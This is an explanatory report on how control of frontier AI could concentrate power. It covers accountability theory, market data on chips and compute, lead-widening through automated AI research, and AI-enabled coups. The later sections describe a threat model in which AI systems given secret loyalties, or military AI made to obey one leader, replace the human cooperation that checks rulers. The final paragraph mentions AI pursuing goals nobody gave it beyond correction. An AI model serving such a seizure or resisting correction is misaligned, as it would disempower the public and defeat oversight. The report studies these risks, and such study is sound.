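# AI and the concentration of power: who controls AI, which AI gets built, and who can hold the controllers to account

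## Power, concentration, direction and accountability defined

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems able to do work that otherwise requires human thought. A few organisations build the most capable ones. Scholars of AI and the concentration of power study what control over such systems lets a few people do to everyone else, how those who already hold power influence which systems developers build, and who can hold either group to account. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) restates the Roman puzzle about guarding the guardians, saying that besides asking whether humans control AI, one has to ask "who controls those who control the AI".

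### How frontier AI comes about, and who decides

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability then reached. Its engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. They train it on vast amounts of text, code and images. At each step the network makes a prediction, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. In later stages the engineers reward the answers and actions they want, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant, or into an agent that uses software tools to carry out long tasks. Staff then test the model, add restrictions, and either sell access over the internet or publish the weights for anyone to download.

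Developing advanced AI takes compute (chips and running time on them), data, researchers, and the capital to pay for them. A few firms design the chips, even fewer can manufacture the best ones, and a few cloud companies own most of the data centres. Some data comes from the open internet, but companies must buy or create the rest. Few researchers know how to run large-scale training, and much of what they know is never published. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, fears economic concentration if advanced AI continues to need heavy capital expenditure and proprietary knowledge, but less so if latecomers can catch up cheaply.

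At an AI developer, the chief executive and a handful of senior staff decide which training runs get the chips, which test results are good enough, and when and to whom to release a model. The board can usually dismiss the chief executive. Investors and cloud companies attach conditions to the money and chips they provide. Governments decide which chips may cross borders, what their own agencies buy and what the law forbids. Most people affected by these decisions influence them only indirectly, as customers or voters.

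### Power

Most later definitions of power start from the German sociologist Max Weber's. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one person in a social relationship can carry out his will "despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. The basis could be money, weapons, charm or a machine. Because power is a probability, it comes in degrees, and an actor has it even before using it.

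*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts this for AI. It defines power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including against the resistance of others. The word "including" means that power can also be exercised when nobody resists. For example, a company that changes how its chatbot describes a political party to a hundred million users has exercised power, even though it may meet no resistance because nobody notices.

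Wealth is distinct from power, and buys it only when someone has power to sell. An official who signs export licences for chips has power even on a modest salary. A wealthy investor may not have much say if their shares carry no votes.

Market share is an even less reliable guide to power. A company with most of the customers has little power over them if they can switch in an afternoon, while a laboratory with no customers may have a great deal if it alone holds the most capable model. Weber granted that a monopolist can dictate the terms of exchange, and that a big bank may be able to force other banks into a cartel, but he did not count this as authority, since the other banks are not taking orders. It becomes authority once the big bank's managers can issue commands, expect obedience whatever the content, and supervise the result. He thought the transition was gradual, with many steps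 between ordinary debt and debt slavery. A ministry that rents an AI model on commercial terms is near the start of this transition. It is further along if it can no longer do its work without the model and has to accept whatever conditions the supplier sets.

Authority, in Weber's sense, is command that people treat as legitimate because the law confers the office, tradition sanctifies it, or they are devoted to an exceptional person. A regulator may have full legal authority over AI companies but very little power over them if none of its staff can interpret a company's test results. Weber also observed that anyone who directs large numbers of people normally needs a staff, and that pay alone does not reliably keep a staff loyal, so rulers cultivate a belief in their own legitimacy. An actor that used machines to do the staff's work would depend less on that belief.

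### Concentration, ordinary and extreme

Power is concentrated when a few actors can make decisions that affect many people, and those people cannot effectively contest them. Both conditions are required. If a committee of nine sets interest rates for a whole country but a legislature can rewrite its mandate, the committee's power is delegated rather than concentrated.

Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only when three conditions all hold. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched in a self-sustaining order that others can neither meaningfully contest nor reverse.

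An actor can acquire this power through uneven access to AI software. A lead may grow slowly, grow quickly if one laboratory's systems begin to improve themselves, or arise all at once if someone hacks the systems, gives them particular loyalties, or seizes them by policy or force. Uneven access to chips and data centres can have the same effect. Power can become concentrated even when access is equal, because actors differ in what they can combine AI with; a government, for example, has a security apparatus that its citizens lack. A developer may also sell its systems to everyone and still keep almost all of the economic gain because of the structure of the market.

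Disempowerment can be political (coups, the erosion of democratic checks, mass surveillance), economic (machines displace paid labour, or whole industries depend on infrastructure that one actor controls), military, or epistemic (control over what people know and believe).

The account of entrenchment is the part that distinguishes AI from earlier technologies. Heads of state and companies have always needed a coalition of generals, officials or directors, any of whom might turn on them; Stead and Hobbs think loyal AI systems could replace that coalition. Ordinary people have had leverage because somebody needed their labour, purchases or military service. Rivals used to overtake leaders, but a self-reinforcing lead in AI might prevent that. Leaders die and values drift, but values that developers build into AI systems could persist. A society may also come to depend on systems for which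 no alternative remains.

Stead and Hobbs give no numbers for these thresholds, such as how severe "severely" is or how long an order must last to count as entrenched. They also acknowledge that repressive regimes and severe inequality already disempower people on a wide scale. Their framework is therefore better for classifying scenarios than for measuring them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a more practical boundary. They argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. On this view, the test is whether people still have a realistic way to reverse the handover.

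### The direction of AI development

Power over AI includes power over the direction of its development. Direction means which capabilities developers build, in what order, how fast, and for whose use.

These choices vary separately. A developer may use its chips to train a system that writes software or one that predicts the shapes of proteins. It may build tools that find security flaws before or after building tools that repair them. It may start the next training run at once or wait until outsiders have tested the last model. It may offer the result to the public, to paying businesses, to a single ministry, or only to its own researchers. Internal use is easy to miss because a model that is never released does not appear in any market statistic.

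Asking who steers AI makes sense only if the technology could develop in more than one way. In *Power and Progress*, which Carvalho discusses at length, the economic historians Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson examine cases from the plough to digital technology. They conclude that whether a new technology raises wages depends partly on institutions, such as workers' ability to bargain and strike, and partly on whether the technology substitutes for human labour or complements it. They recommend steering AI towards "machine usefulness", their term for tools that make people more productive. This recommendation assumes that somebody chooses how AI develops and could choose differently, although one may doubt that developers have so much freedom.

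### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a court, a parliament, a regulator or an audit office. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether a given body is accountable at all. He traces the word back to 1085, when William I of England required the property holders in his realm to render a count of what they possessed. He notes that the relation has since reversed, and citizens now expect the authorities to render account to them.

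First, the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The duty may be formal or informal, and Bovens allows actors to impose it on themselves, as with voluntary audits. He excludes accounts given at the actor's own discretion or addressed to the world at large, so a company's blog post about its safety work does not by itself count as account-giving.

The forum must also be able to ask questions and to challenge whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. A board that receives a slide presentation it cannot check barely meets this condition.

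Then the forum passes judgement. It approves the accounts, denounces the policy, or finds the conduct unlawful.

Finally, the actor may face consequences. Scholars disagree about whether this belongs in the definition, since some consider reporting, justifying and debating enough. Bovens includes it because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information, even if the forum never punishes anyone. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman may secure redress without formal power to punish, and because forums reward as well as blame. Consequences can also come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste, parliament then presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency.

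This narrow definition distinguishes accountability from transparency, consultation and control. Transparency gives a forum information but does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. Consultation lets people speak before a decision, whereas accountability mostly comes after one. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders, incentives and regulations, which direct conduct without requiring anyone to justify it.

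Responsibility is the concept closest to accountability, and many languages use one word for both. Dutch distinguishes *verantwoordelijkheid* (responsibility) from *verantwoording* (accountability), though both derive from the verb "to answer" (Bovens, 2007, *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*). A person can feel responsible or have good intentions alone, but accountability requires a second party. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality praised in an official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold that official to account. A conscientious chief executive may have the virtue without being subject to any such mechanism.

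Two complications matter for AI companies. The first is what Bovens calls the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that a forum struggles to find the one who should answer for it. AI companies have this problem in full, because a model passes through data teams, training teams, testers and executives before it reaches a user. The second is that accountability is always *to* somebody. Bovens wrote about public bodies, which owe an account to the public more or less by definition. A private company owes one to its shareholders, and it may answer to them promptly and thoroughly while owing almost nothing to the people its decisions affect.

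### Why a kind master is still a master

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition that runs from ancient Rome through Machiavelli to the American founders, argues that the missing forum is a great loss even if the people in charge mean well. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) defines domination as being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other", which includes a Roman slave with a kindly master.

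Pettit reaches this by comparing three accounts of freedom. Thomas Hobbes held that something makes you unfree only if it prevents you from doing what you want. On that account, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison, which cannot be right. Isaiah Berlin avoided this by requiring that every door be open, including the doors you don't want to use. Pettit also requires that there be no doorkeeper who can close any of them at his own discretion. If there is one, you need his permission to go where you like, even when all the doors are open. Under Pettit's rough check, the eyeball test, free people can look one another in the eye without an imbalance of power giving them good reason for fear or deference.

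*Digital Domination* (2025) applies this to AI. It argues that algorithms and the companies behind them can interfere with what people do and think, while people have no power over them in return, and that multinational technology companies are hard to hold accountable within a system of nation states. It proposes giving users some "counter-control".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) surveys well-known difficulties with this idea. If the mere capacity to interfere is domination, then every strong person dominates every weak one, and every devoted carer dominates the patient. Marilyn Friedman proposes counting only actual or attempted interference. Victoria Costa replies that a woman who escapes her husband's interference by ingratiating herself with him would then count as undominated, which seems wrong. A more promising fix is to count only what an actor can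 do without risk of penalty, so a carer who would face prosecution for abuse does not dominate the patient.

Republican theorists also disagree about how to remedy domination. Frank Lovett argued in his earlier work that public, reliably enforced rules reduce domination even if the powerful wrote them for their own benefit. Pettit wants the people who live under the power to control it. An AI developer that wrote and published its own rules and submitted to outside enforcement would satisfy Lovett's earlier view but not Pettit's. Neither accepts self-restraint alone, because on the republican view a promise to use power gently does not reduce domination.

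### Three cases

If a single company had the only highly capable AI in the world, it would have concentrated power, even if its founders sincerely wanted everyone to benefit and offered access cheaply. It is less clear whether this would be extreme concentration in Stead and Hobbs's sense, because they hold that acquired power causes harm only when someone uses it to disempower others, which these founders have not done. Pettit would say that the harm is already there, since everyone depends on the founders' continued goodwill. A reader who cares only about outcomes can reject Pettit's view and still worry, because founders die, sell their shares and change their minds, and nothing binds their successors. Both views support much the same checks, for different reasons. They differ only where the checks would make the outcome worse, for example by delaying a cure, and there Pettit has to hold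 that freedom from domination is worth a somewhat worse outcome.

If an elected government nationalised the same company, its command would have legal authority, and a parliament, courts, auditors and voters would serve as forums for holding it to account. But republicans have long recognised that a state strong enough to protect citizens from private masters could become their master itself. To check for this, Pettit uses the tough-luck test, under which people who lose out from a law should be able to regard the result as bad luck, and not as the work of a hostile or indifferent will. For this he wants three forms of popular control. Disciplinary control limits what officials can do, through the rule of law, checks and balances and entrenched rights. Contestatory control lets people challenge officials in the courts, the media and the streets. Selectional control lets people choose who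 governs, mostly by election.

Elections are thus one requirement among several. If the government classifies its AI programme, elections continue, but journalists and courts lose the information they need to contest how it is run, so contestatory control over the programme lapses. Nationalisation may also replace several competing controllers with one. Nationalisation passes Pettit's test if all the forms of control extend to the AI programme itself, though even then his critics doubt that an individual citizen meaningfully controls a modern state.

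The last case is a company that publishes the weights of its models and answers to nobody. It gives up much of its power over users, who can run and modify their own copies without a gatekeeper being able to take them away. But it has no forum to answer to, no duty to explain itself and no prospect of consequences, so it is very open and still as unaccountable as the benevolent monopolist. It has dispersed power over the published model but kept power over direction, because it decides what to train next, whether to test it and whether to keep publishing. Each release is also a decision by a few people that affects many and that nobody can reverse. Running a large model takes chips, so those who own the chips gain most from the published weights.

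### The claim in three links

With these terms fixed, the claim that AI and power reinforce each other comes apart into links that evidence can support or undermine separately.

The claim that control of AI yields power is stronger if those with privileged access to capable systems, or to the chips they run on, get outcomes that others resist. It is weaker if competitors catch up cheaply, customers can easily leave, or governments can overrule developers whenever they choose.

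The claim that power steers AI is true only if people with money, office or compute change what developers build, in what order, how fast or for whom. It would be false if developers under different owners and governments built much the same things at much the same pace because the science or consumer demand left them little choice.

Weak accountability lets both continue. Evidence for this link would be a difference in conduct between actors who answer to a forum with real powers and actors who answer to none. The link is weak if competition, reputation or conscience restrains developers just as well, or if forums exist but change nothing.

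Carvalho describes a scenario in which all the links hold. Governments under geopolitical pressure and desperate for growth give AI companies their own legal regime. The companies use this advantage to absorb other industries and merge into the security state, and can then harm disfavoured firms and whole countries by withholding their systems. He presents this as a tail risk, an extreme and unlikely outcome. Each step needs its own evidence. Proof that AI confers power would not show that powerful actors direct its development, or that a stronger accountability forum would have stopped them.

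## How concentrated control over AI is, and what could widen a lead

Some layers of the AI industry have far fewer alternatives to the leading suppliers than others. One company designs most AI chips, and another manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Five companies own most of the computing capacity. But no model developer has stayed ahead for long since early 2024.

### Chips and the factories that make them

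Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia, the American chip designer, at 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia sells to outside customers, whereas Google has so far designed its chips, called TPUs, mainly for its own data centres. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay and Google's at the lower price Google pays its suppliers. A market share calculated this way overstates Nvidia's part in the world's actual computing.

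Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", converting each chip according to how many simple operations it can perform per second. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and Google's latest TPU counts as about 2.3 of them. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of them to Google's TPUs. Nvidia's share of the total therefore cannot be much above 80%, and subtracting the chips of AMD, Amazon and Huawei makes it lower still. This is consistent with the 83%, which covers a single quarter rather than several years of sales.

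Nvidia is weaker in China, largely because of decisions by the US and Chinese governments. The US tightened its export controls in 2025, official shipments paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60% as Beijing pushes data centres towards domestic chips, though it judges those chips to be five to ten years behind.

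Nvidia owns no chip factories. Like AMD and most other designers of AI chips, it relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Stead and Hobbs say TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. That figure is rough, since the category also includes processors for phones and laptops, and its boundary moves with each new generation. But competing chip designers do depend on the same factories, most of which are in Taiwan.

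Neither headline number covers memory, almost all of which comes from three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI-chip components between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while the logic dies that do the calculating stayed near 13–14%. Spending is a poor guide to leverage here, because a chip designer that can't get logic dies has no product, even though they are a small part of the cost.

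### Who owns the compute, and who uses it

The last of Stead and Hobbs's three figures, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of global AI compute, does not fit the best ownership data. Epoch AI estimates that those three companies, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Meta owned about a tenth of the world total, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google could not have owned much more than 61%, even if Oracle had owned nothing.

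The claim may come from one or both of two similar published statements. A shorter Epoch AI summary of its ownership data puts the share of the same five companies at "about two-thirds". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent) have two thirds of the whole cloud market, which includes ordinary web hosting and storage. The claim may combine the companies named in one statement with the subject of the other. It could still be true in a looser sense of control, because Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud firms and lets it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The safer figure is 71% for five companies.

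Google owns the most AI compute, around 5 million H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of the world's total. OpenAI rents its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives tentative estimates of how much compute each developer used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10–15% of the chips then running. Anthropic probably used at least 1 million, and Elon Musk's xAI used 600,000 to 700,000. The frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together used perhaps 15% of the world total, because their parent companies also need chips to serve cloud customers and to choose which posts and advertisements people see. In total, the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to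 smaller developers, to people running open-weight models, and to fields such as biology and robotics.

Some companies that rent computing power to AI developers also compete with them. Google supplies Anthropic and competes with it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. A supplier in this position could in principle raise the price or decline to renew. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that owners had more bargaining power than renters. AI developers have responded by renting from more suppliers. OpenAI added Google and then Amazon, and Anthropic added CoreWeave.

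Smaller tenants have less room to do this. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, reviews how concentration affects rights in the European Union. He sees the greatest risk where people need a service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and there is no effective way to have them reviewed. Anthropic can negotiate its way out of some of these conditions. A university group that has built its work around one company's cloud credits usually can't, and it may also be unable to check that company's claims about its own models. Marciniak's article is a narrative review, so it identifies these mechanisms but doesn't measure how common they are.

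### Capital, countries and controlling shareholders

Few organisations can pay for this. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. This spending already consumes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Young companies can spend on that scale only with outside money, and much of it has come from the cloud companies. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic. CSET lists investment in start-ups as one way the big three have used their position in cloud computing to expand into AI.

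Concentration is greater by country than by company. The market research firm IDC (2026) attributes 75.7% of world spending on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026 to the United States and 8.7% to China. Chinese companies own an even smaller share of the world's existing AI computing power, just over 5%, which is less than any one of the leading American owners has. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggling may have brought in more than 100,000 chips in 2024, but closing the gap would take millions. Most other countries have very little AI computing power. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports an Oxford study that found AI data centres in only 33 countries, with a handful each in Africa and South America. Company-by-company figures don't show that an American chip company, five American owners of compute and most of the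 leading developers are all subject to US law.

They also leave out the individuals who control these companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half at Alphabet, and Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. When Meta turned sharply towards frontier AI in 2025, Zuckerberg personally recruited researchers and promised his new laboratory industry-leading levels of compute. He could redirect roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and all the other shareholders together could not have outvoted him.

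### Measuring concentration, and what the measure leaves out

Competition authorities measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones.

Nvidia's 83% share of the AI chip market alone contributes 83² = 6,889 to the index. Its rivals would add almost nothing if the remaining 17% were split among thousands of tiny firms, and 17² = 289 if one firm held all of it, so the index lies between 6,889 and 7,178. The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and the 2010 version set the line at 2,500. Any firm with a share above about 42% exceeds 1,800 on its own. The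 market would therefore count as highly concentrated despite the doubts about measuring by value, since Nvidia alone would contribute 3,600 even with a 60% share.

| Layer | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips by value, first quarter of 2026 | Nvidia 83% (Stead and Hobbs) | 6,889 to 7,178 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC about 90% (Stead and Hobbs) | about 8,100 to 8,200 |
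| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Google about 25%, four others 46% together (Epoch AI) | at least about 1,150 |
| AI infrastructure spending by country, first quarter of 2026 | United States 75.7%, China 8.7% (IDC) | at least about 5,800 |

The compute row is the exception, because ownership of the world's AI compute is not highly concentrated under the American guidelines. Google's quarter of the compute contributes 625. If the other four companies had equal shares of 11.5%, they would add 529, and small owners would add little more. Unequal shares among the four would raise the total somewhat, but it would stay below the guidelines' threshold of 1,800.

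This result reflects the limits of the index as well as the concentration of compute. The index counts Google and Anthropic as unconnected, although Google partly owns Anthropic, supplies it and competes with it. It doesn't distinguish between a company with widely dispersed shareholders and one that a single person controls. It also covers only one market at a time. Marciniak argues for examining the network of dependencies that connects chips, cloud contracts, developer tools, data and access to users, because several models that look like alternatives may all run on the same cloud or the same supplier's chips. The guidelines are meant for judging mergers, so a score of 6,889 is mainly a reason for officials to be suspicious if Nvidia tries to buy a competitor.

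### Rivalry among the models

How long a developer stays ahead is a better measure of concentration among the models themselves than market share. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests of language models into a single score. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the middle of 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

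Those 17 changes were between models, so they include cases where a developer replaced its own best model. The visualisation group Globaia counts 12 changes between developers in the same index since GPT-4. Some of these may be noise, because the leaders are so close together. In spring 2026 the best models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between about 155 and 159, with overlapping margins of error. This closeness is evidence against any one of them having pulled far ahead. It is weaker evidence that power is dispersed, since the lead keeps passing among the same four or five companies.

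Open-weight models widen the competition. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Four months may understate the gap, because 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, and of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026.

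A model that trails the leaders by half a year can still do a great deal. GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Anyone with enough chips to run the model has that capability. Whether the leaders' extra months give them power over everyone else depends on what only they can do in that time, and this could change if the lead grew to years.

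### How revenue and compute could widen a lead

Marciniak describes a cumulative advantage in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers and developers, and the revenue pays for more compute. Company figures show parts of this cycle. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April the company signed large new contracts with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

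Epoch AI shows what would happen if such a difference persisted. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple that amount every year, while the world total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching 20% × (4/3)⁵, or about 84%, after five. This arithmetic is deliberately naive, but it shows how a seemingly modest difference in growth rates could turn a fairly open part of the AI industry into a closed one within five years.

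As the two companies approach the whole of the world's chip supply, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year from a base of around $1 trillion. Unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, that isn't feasible, and the two companies' growth will have to slow.

Events since 2023 also count against a simple version of the loop. Anthropic gained on OpenAI in revenue even though it reportedly spent just over 40% as much on cloud compute in both 2024 and 2025. Google has more AI compute than any other company, but in May 2026 Epoch AI judged Google's lab to be behind both OpenAI and Anthropic at writing software autonomously. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, yet was spending heavily to catch up. Companies need compute to lead, but so far it has not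 been enough to keep any of them in front.

### How automating AI research could widen it faster

A developer could also widen its lead by using its AI systems for research. Improving a model involves proposing a change to the training method, writing the code, testing the change at small scale and interpreting the result. If AI systems do more of this work, the developer with the best system gets the most help, and its staff can use a new model before customers do. That help lets the developer build its next model sooner, which in turn helps more. This feedback loop doesn't have to wait for customers, unlike the one through revenue.

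Automated AI researchers would still need chips to run experiments. Ten thousand of them sharing a data centre built for the experiments of a few hundred people would spend much of their time waiting. A developer gains most from automation if it has both a leading model and plenty of compute, so concentrated control over chips and data centres could further concentrate control over AI models.

A temporary speed-up could turn a four-month lead into a 16-month one. Suppose two developers both gain 15 index points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI measures for the frontier since September 2024. That is 1.25 points a month, so a follower four months behind trails by 5 points. Suppose also that automated research doubles the leader's pace for one year and leaves the follower's unchanged. The leader gains 30 points and the follower 15, so the gap grows to 5 + 30 − 15 = 20 points, which the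 follower would need 16 months to cover at its unchanged pace. Each month at double speed adds a month to the lag, and the 20-point gap remains if the leader then returns to its old pace.

How much a speed-up widens the lead depends on how long the leader has it to itself. If the follower achieves the same doubling four months later, the gap grows from 5 points to 10 in the meantime and then stays there. Both developers now gain 30 points a year, so 10 points is four months of progress, and the follower is no further behind in time than it was at the start. But it is twice as far behind in capability, which could matter if the extra points let the leader do something decisive, such as break into systems that the follower can't yet defend.

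The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a rough precedent. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Since then the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without this ability. A company able to keep the method to itself would have opened a large gap, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 at the end of March 2025, three and a half months after o1's release. Rivals could use o1, see that the approach worked and build their own version.

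Automated research might not spread so easily. Followers catch up by hiring the leader's employees, reading what it publishes, and training their own models on its models' answers, a technique called distillation. Distillation requires access to the model, so a developer could prevent it by keeping its best system for internal research. Competitors might not even know what they were trying to copy.

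If one developer's progress had begun to accelerate alone, the top scores should be rising faster than before and the same developer should be staying in the lead. Neither had happened by mid-2026. The top scores have risen at a steady rate since late 2024, and leads have lasted weeks. Open-weight models fell slightly further behind, from about three months in October 2025 to about four in May 2026, but that change is too small to support much of a conclusion. All these measurements depend on models that outsiders can test, so a lead that a developer kept inside its own laboratory would become visible only when it released the results or used them.

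## How AI could let a small group seize or keep political power

A long technical lead would not by itself put anyone in charge of a country. Governments command soldiers, police and officials, and until now anyone who wanted to take over a state, or hold on to one, has needed many of those people to go along. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove that need. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group or even one person illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

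1. Rulers depend on the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse.
2. AI could replace that cooperation.
3. A few people could direct the AI that replaces it.
4. Existing checks would not adapt in time.

If all four premises are true, a small group could seize or keep power without broad support. Only the premise that rulers depend on other people has solid evidence today. There is partial evidence that a few people could direct the AI, since a handful of companies build the leading models, but nobody yet commands an AI workforce as large as the argument requires. The other two premises are forecasts. No army has replaced its soldiers with machines, and nobody can know how fast legislatures and courts would react if one did. Davidson and his co-authors say the risk depends on AI far more capable than anything available when they published in April 2025.

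### Why rulers need other people

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built a general account of this dependence, selectorate theory, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in who leads. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In a two-party democracy that is about half the voters, and in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen officers. Leaders keep the coalition's support by spending on public goods such as roads and courts, which benefit everybody, or on private rewards such as contracts and bribes, which only members receive.

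The number of supporters a ruler needs determines whether private payments or public goods, such as roads, buy more support. A ruler with $1 billion to spend can give 100 generals $10 million each, and no road is worth that much to a general. Divided among 10 million voters, the same money comes to $100 each, and most of them would rather have the road. So the theory predicts that rulers who need few supporters will govern for the benefit of those supporters.

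It also explains why members of a small coalition rarely desert. A general who backs a challenger can't be sure of a place in the next regime. If the coalition has W members drawn from a selectorate of S, his chance under the theory is W/S, or 1% for 100 places and 10,000 eligible people. So he stays loyal, and the ruler can pay him less than he might otherwise demand. Political scientists dispute how much coalition size explains beyond what democracy in general explains. The argument about AI depends only on the theory's starting point, that W is never zero because somebody has to carry the guns and collect the taxes. If machines did both, W could fall almost to nothing, and the ruler would no longer have to win anyone's support with roads or bribes.

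Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) examines how soldiers choose sides during a coup. Davidson summarises the book in episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Few soldiers want to fight their own countrymen, so in a crisis most want to be on the winning side, and each acts on what he expects the others to do. Before a coup, even soldiers who hate the government obey it because they expect their colleagues to. Plotters succeed if they can make the whole army believe that the outcome is already settled. A majority may then submit to a minority it dislikes, because nobody can safely ask what the others think.

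Very small forces have toppled governments. Forethought lists coups by 60 troops in Dahomey in 1967 and by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. It also lists Gabon, where 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in the 1960s, though French troops restored him to power within days.

These cases are consistent with the first premise, even though ten soldiers are not many. The ten won because thousands of others stood aside, and any sizeable part of those thousands could have stopped them. People can also refuse to cooperate after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back when discontent spread, because the country could not function without everyone else's cooperation. The same need for cooperation protects the constitution in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to uphold it and coup attempts are rare.

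### Sudden seizure and slow accumulation

In executive aggrandisement, a leader who came to office lawfully fills the courts with loyalists, weakens the legislature and changes the rules, often by legal steps, until nothing can check him. This takes years, whereas a military coup takes days and breaks the law openly. Davidson calls the completed process an executive coup and gives Venezuela as the fullest example. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, yet it is hard to name the day it changed. Davidson thinks mature democracies are well protected against military coups but noticeably less so against their own presidents. A problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours is a little more reassuring. *Extreme power concentration* describes backsliding all the way to dictatorship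 as rare, and coups in mature democracies as almost unknown.

AI would help these two kinds of plotter in different ways. A sudden seizure needs force, so AI could help with it only once plotters have weapons that work without soldiers, or can take control of such weapons. A president who is accumulating power mostly needs staff to run the surveillance, draft the decrees, write the propaganda and find the weak points in the constitution. Some of them will have scruples, and he also has to offer his supporters a justification they can believe in. AI systems could do much of this work without being given a justification, and long before any army had replaced its infantry.

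In the scenario Davidson considers most plausible for the United States, a president insists that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, overrides the people who object, and then ignores one check on his power after another. He would use as little force as possible, because he gains from looking legitimate. But protesters could no longer count on soldiers being reluctant to act against them, because the president could use military AI that lacks that reluctance.

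Both kinds of seizure leave a human in charge. In a loss of human control, AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them, and nobody can correct them, not even the person who deployed them.

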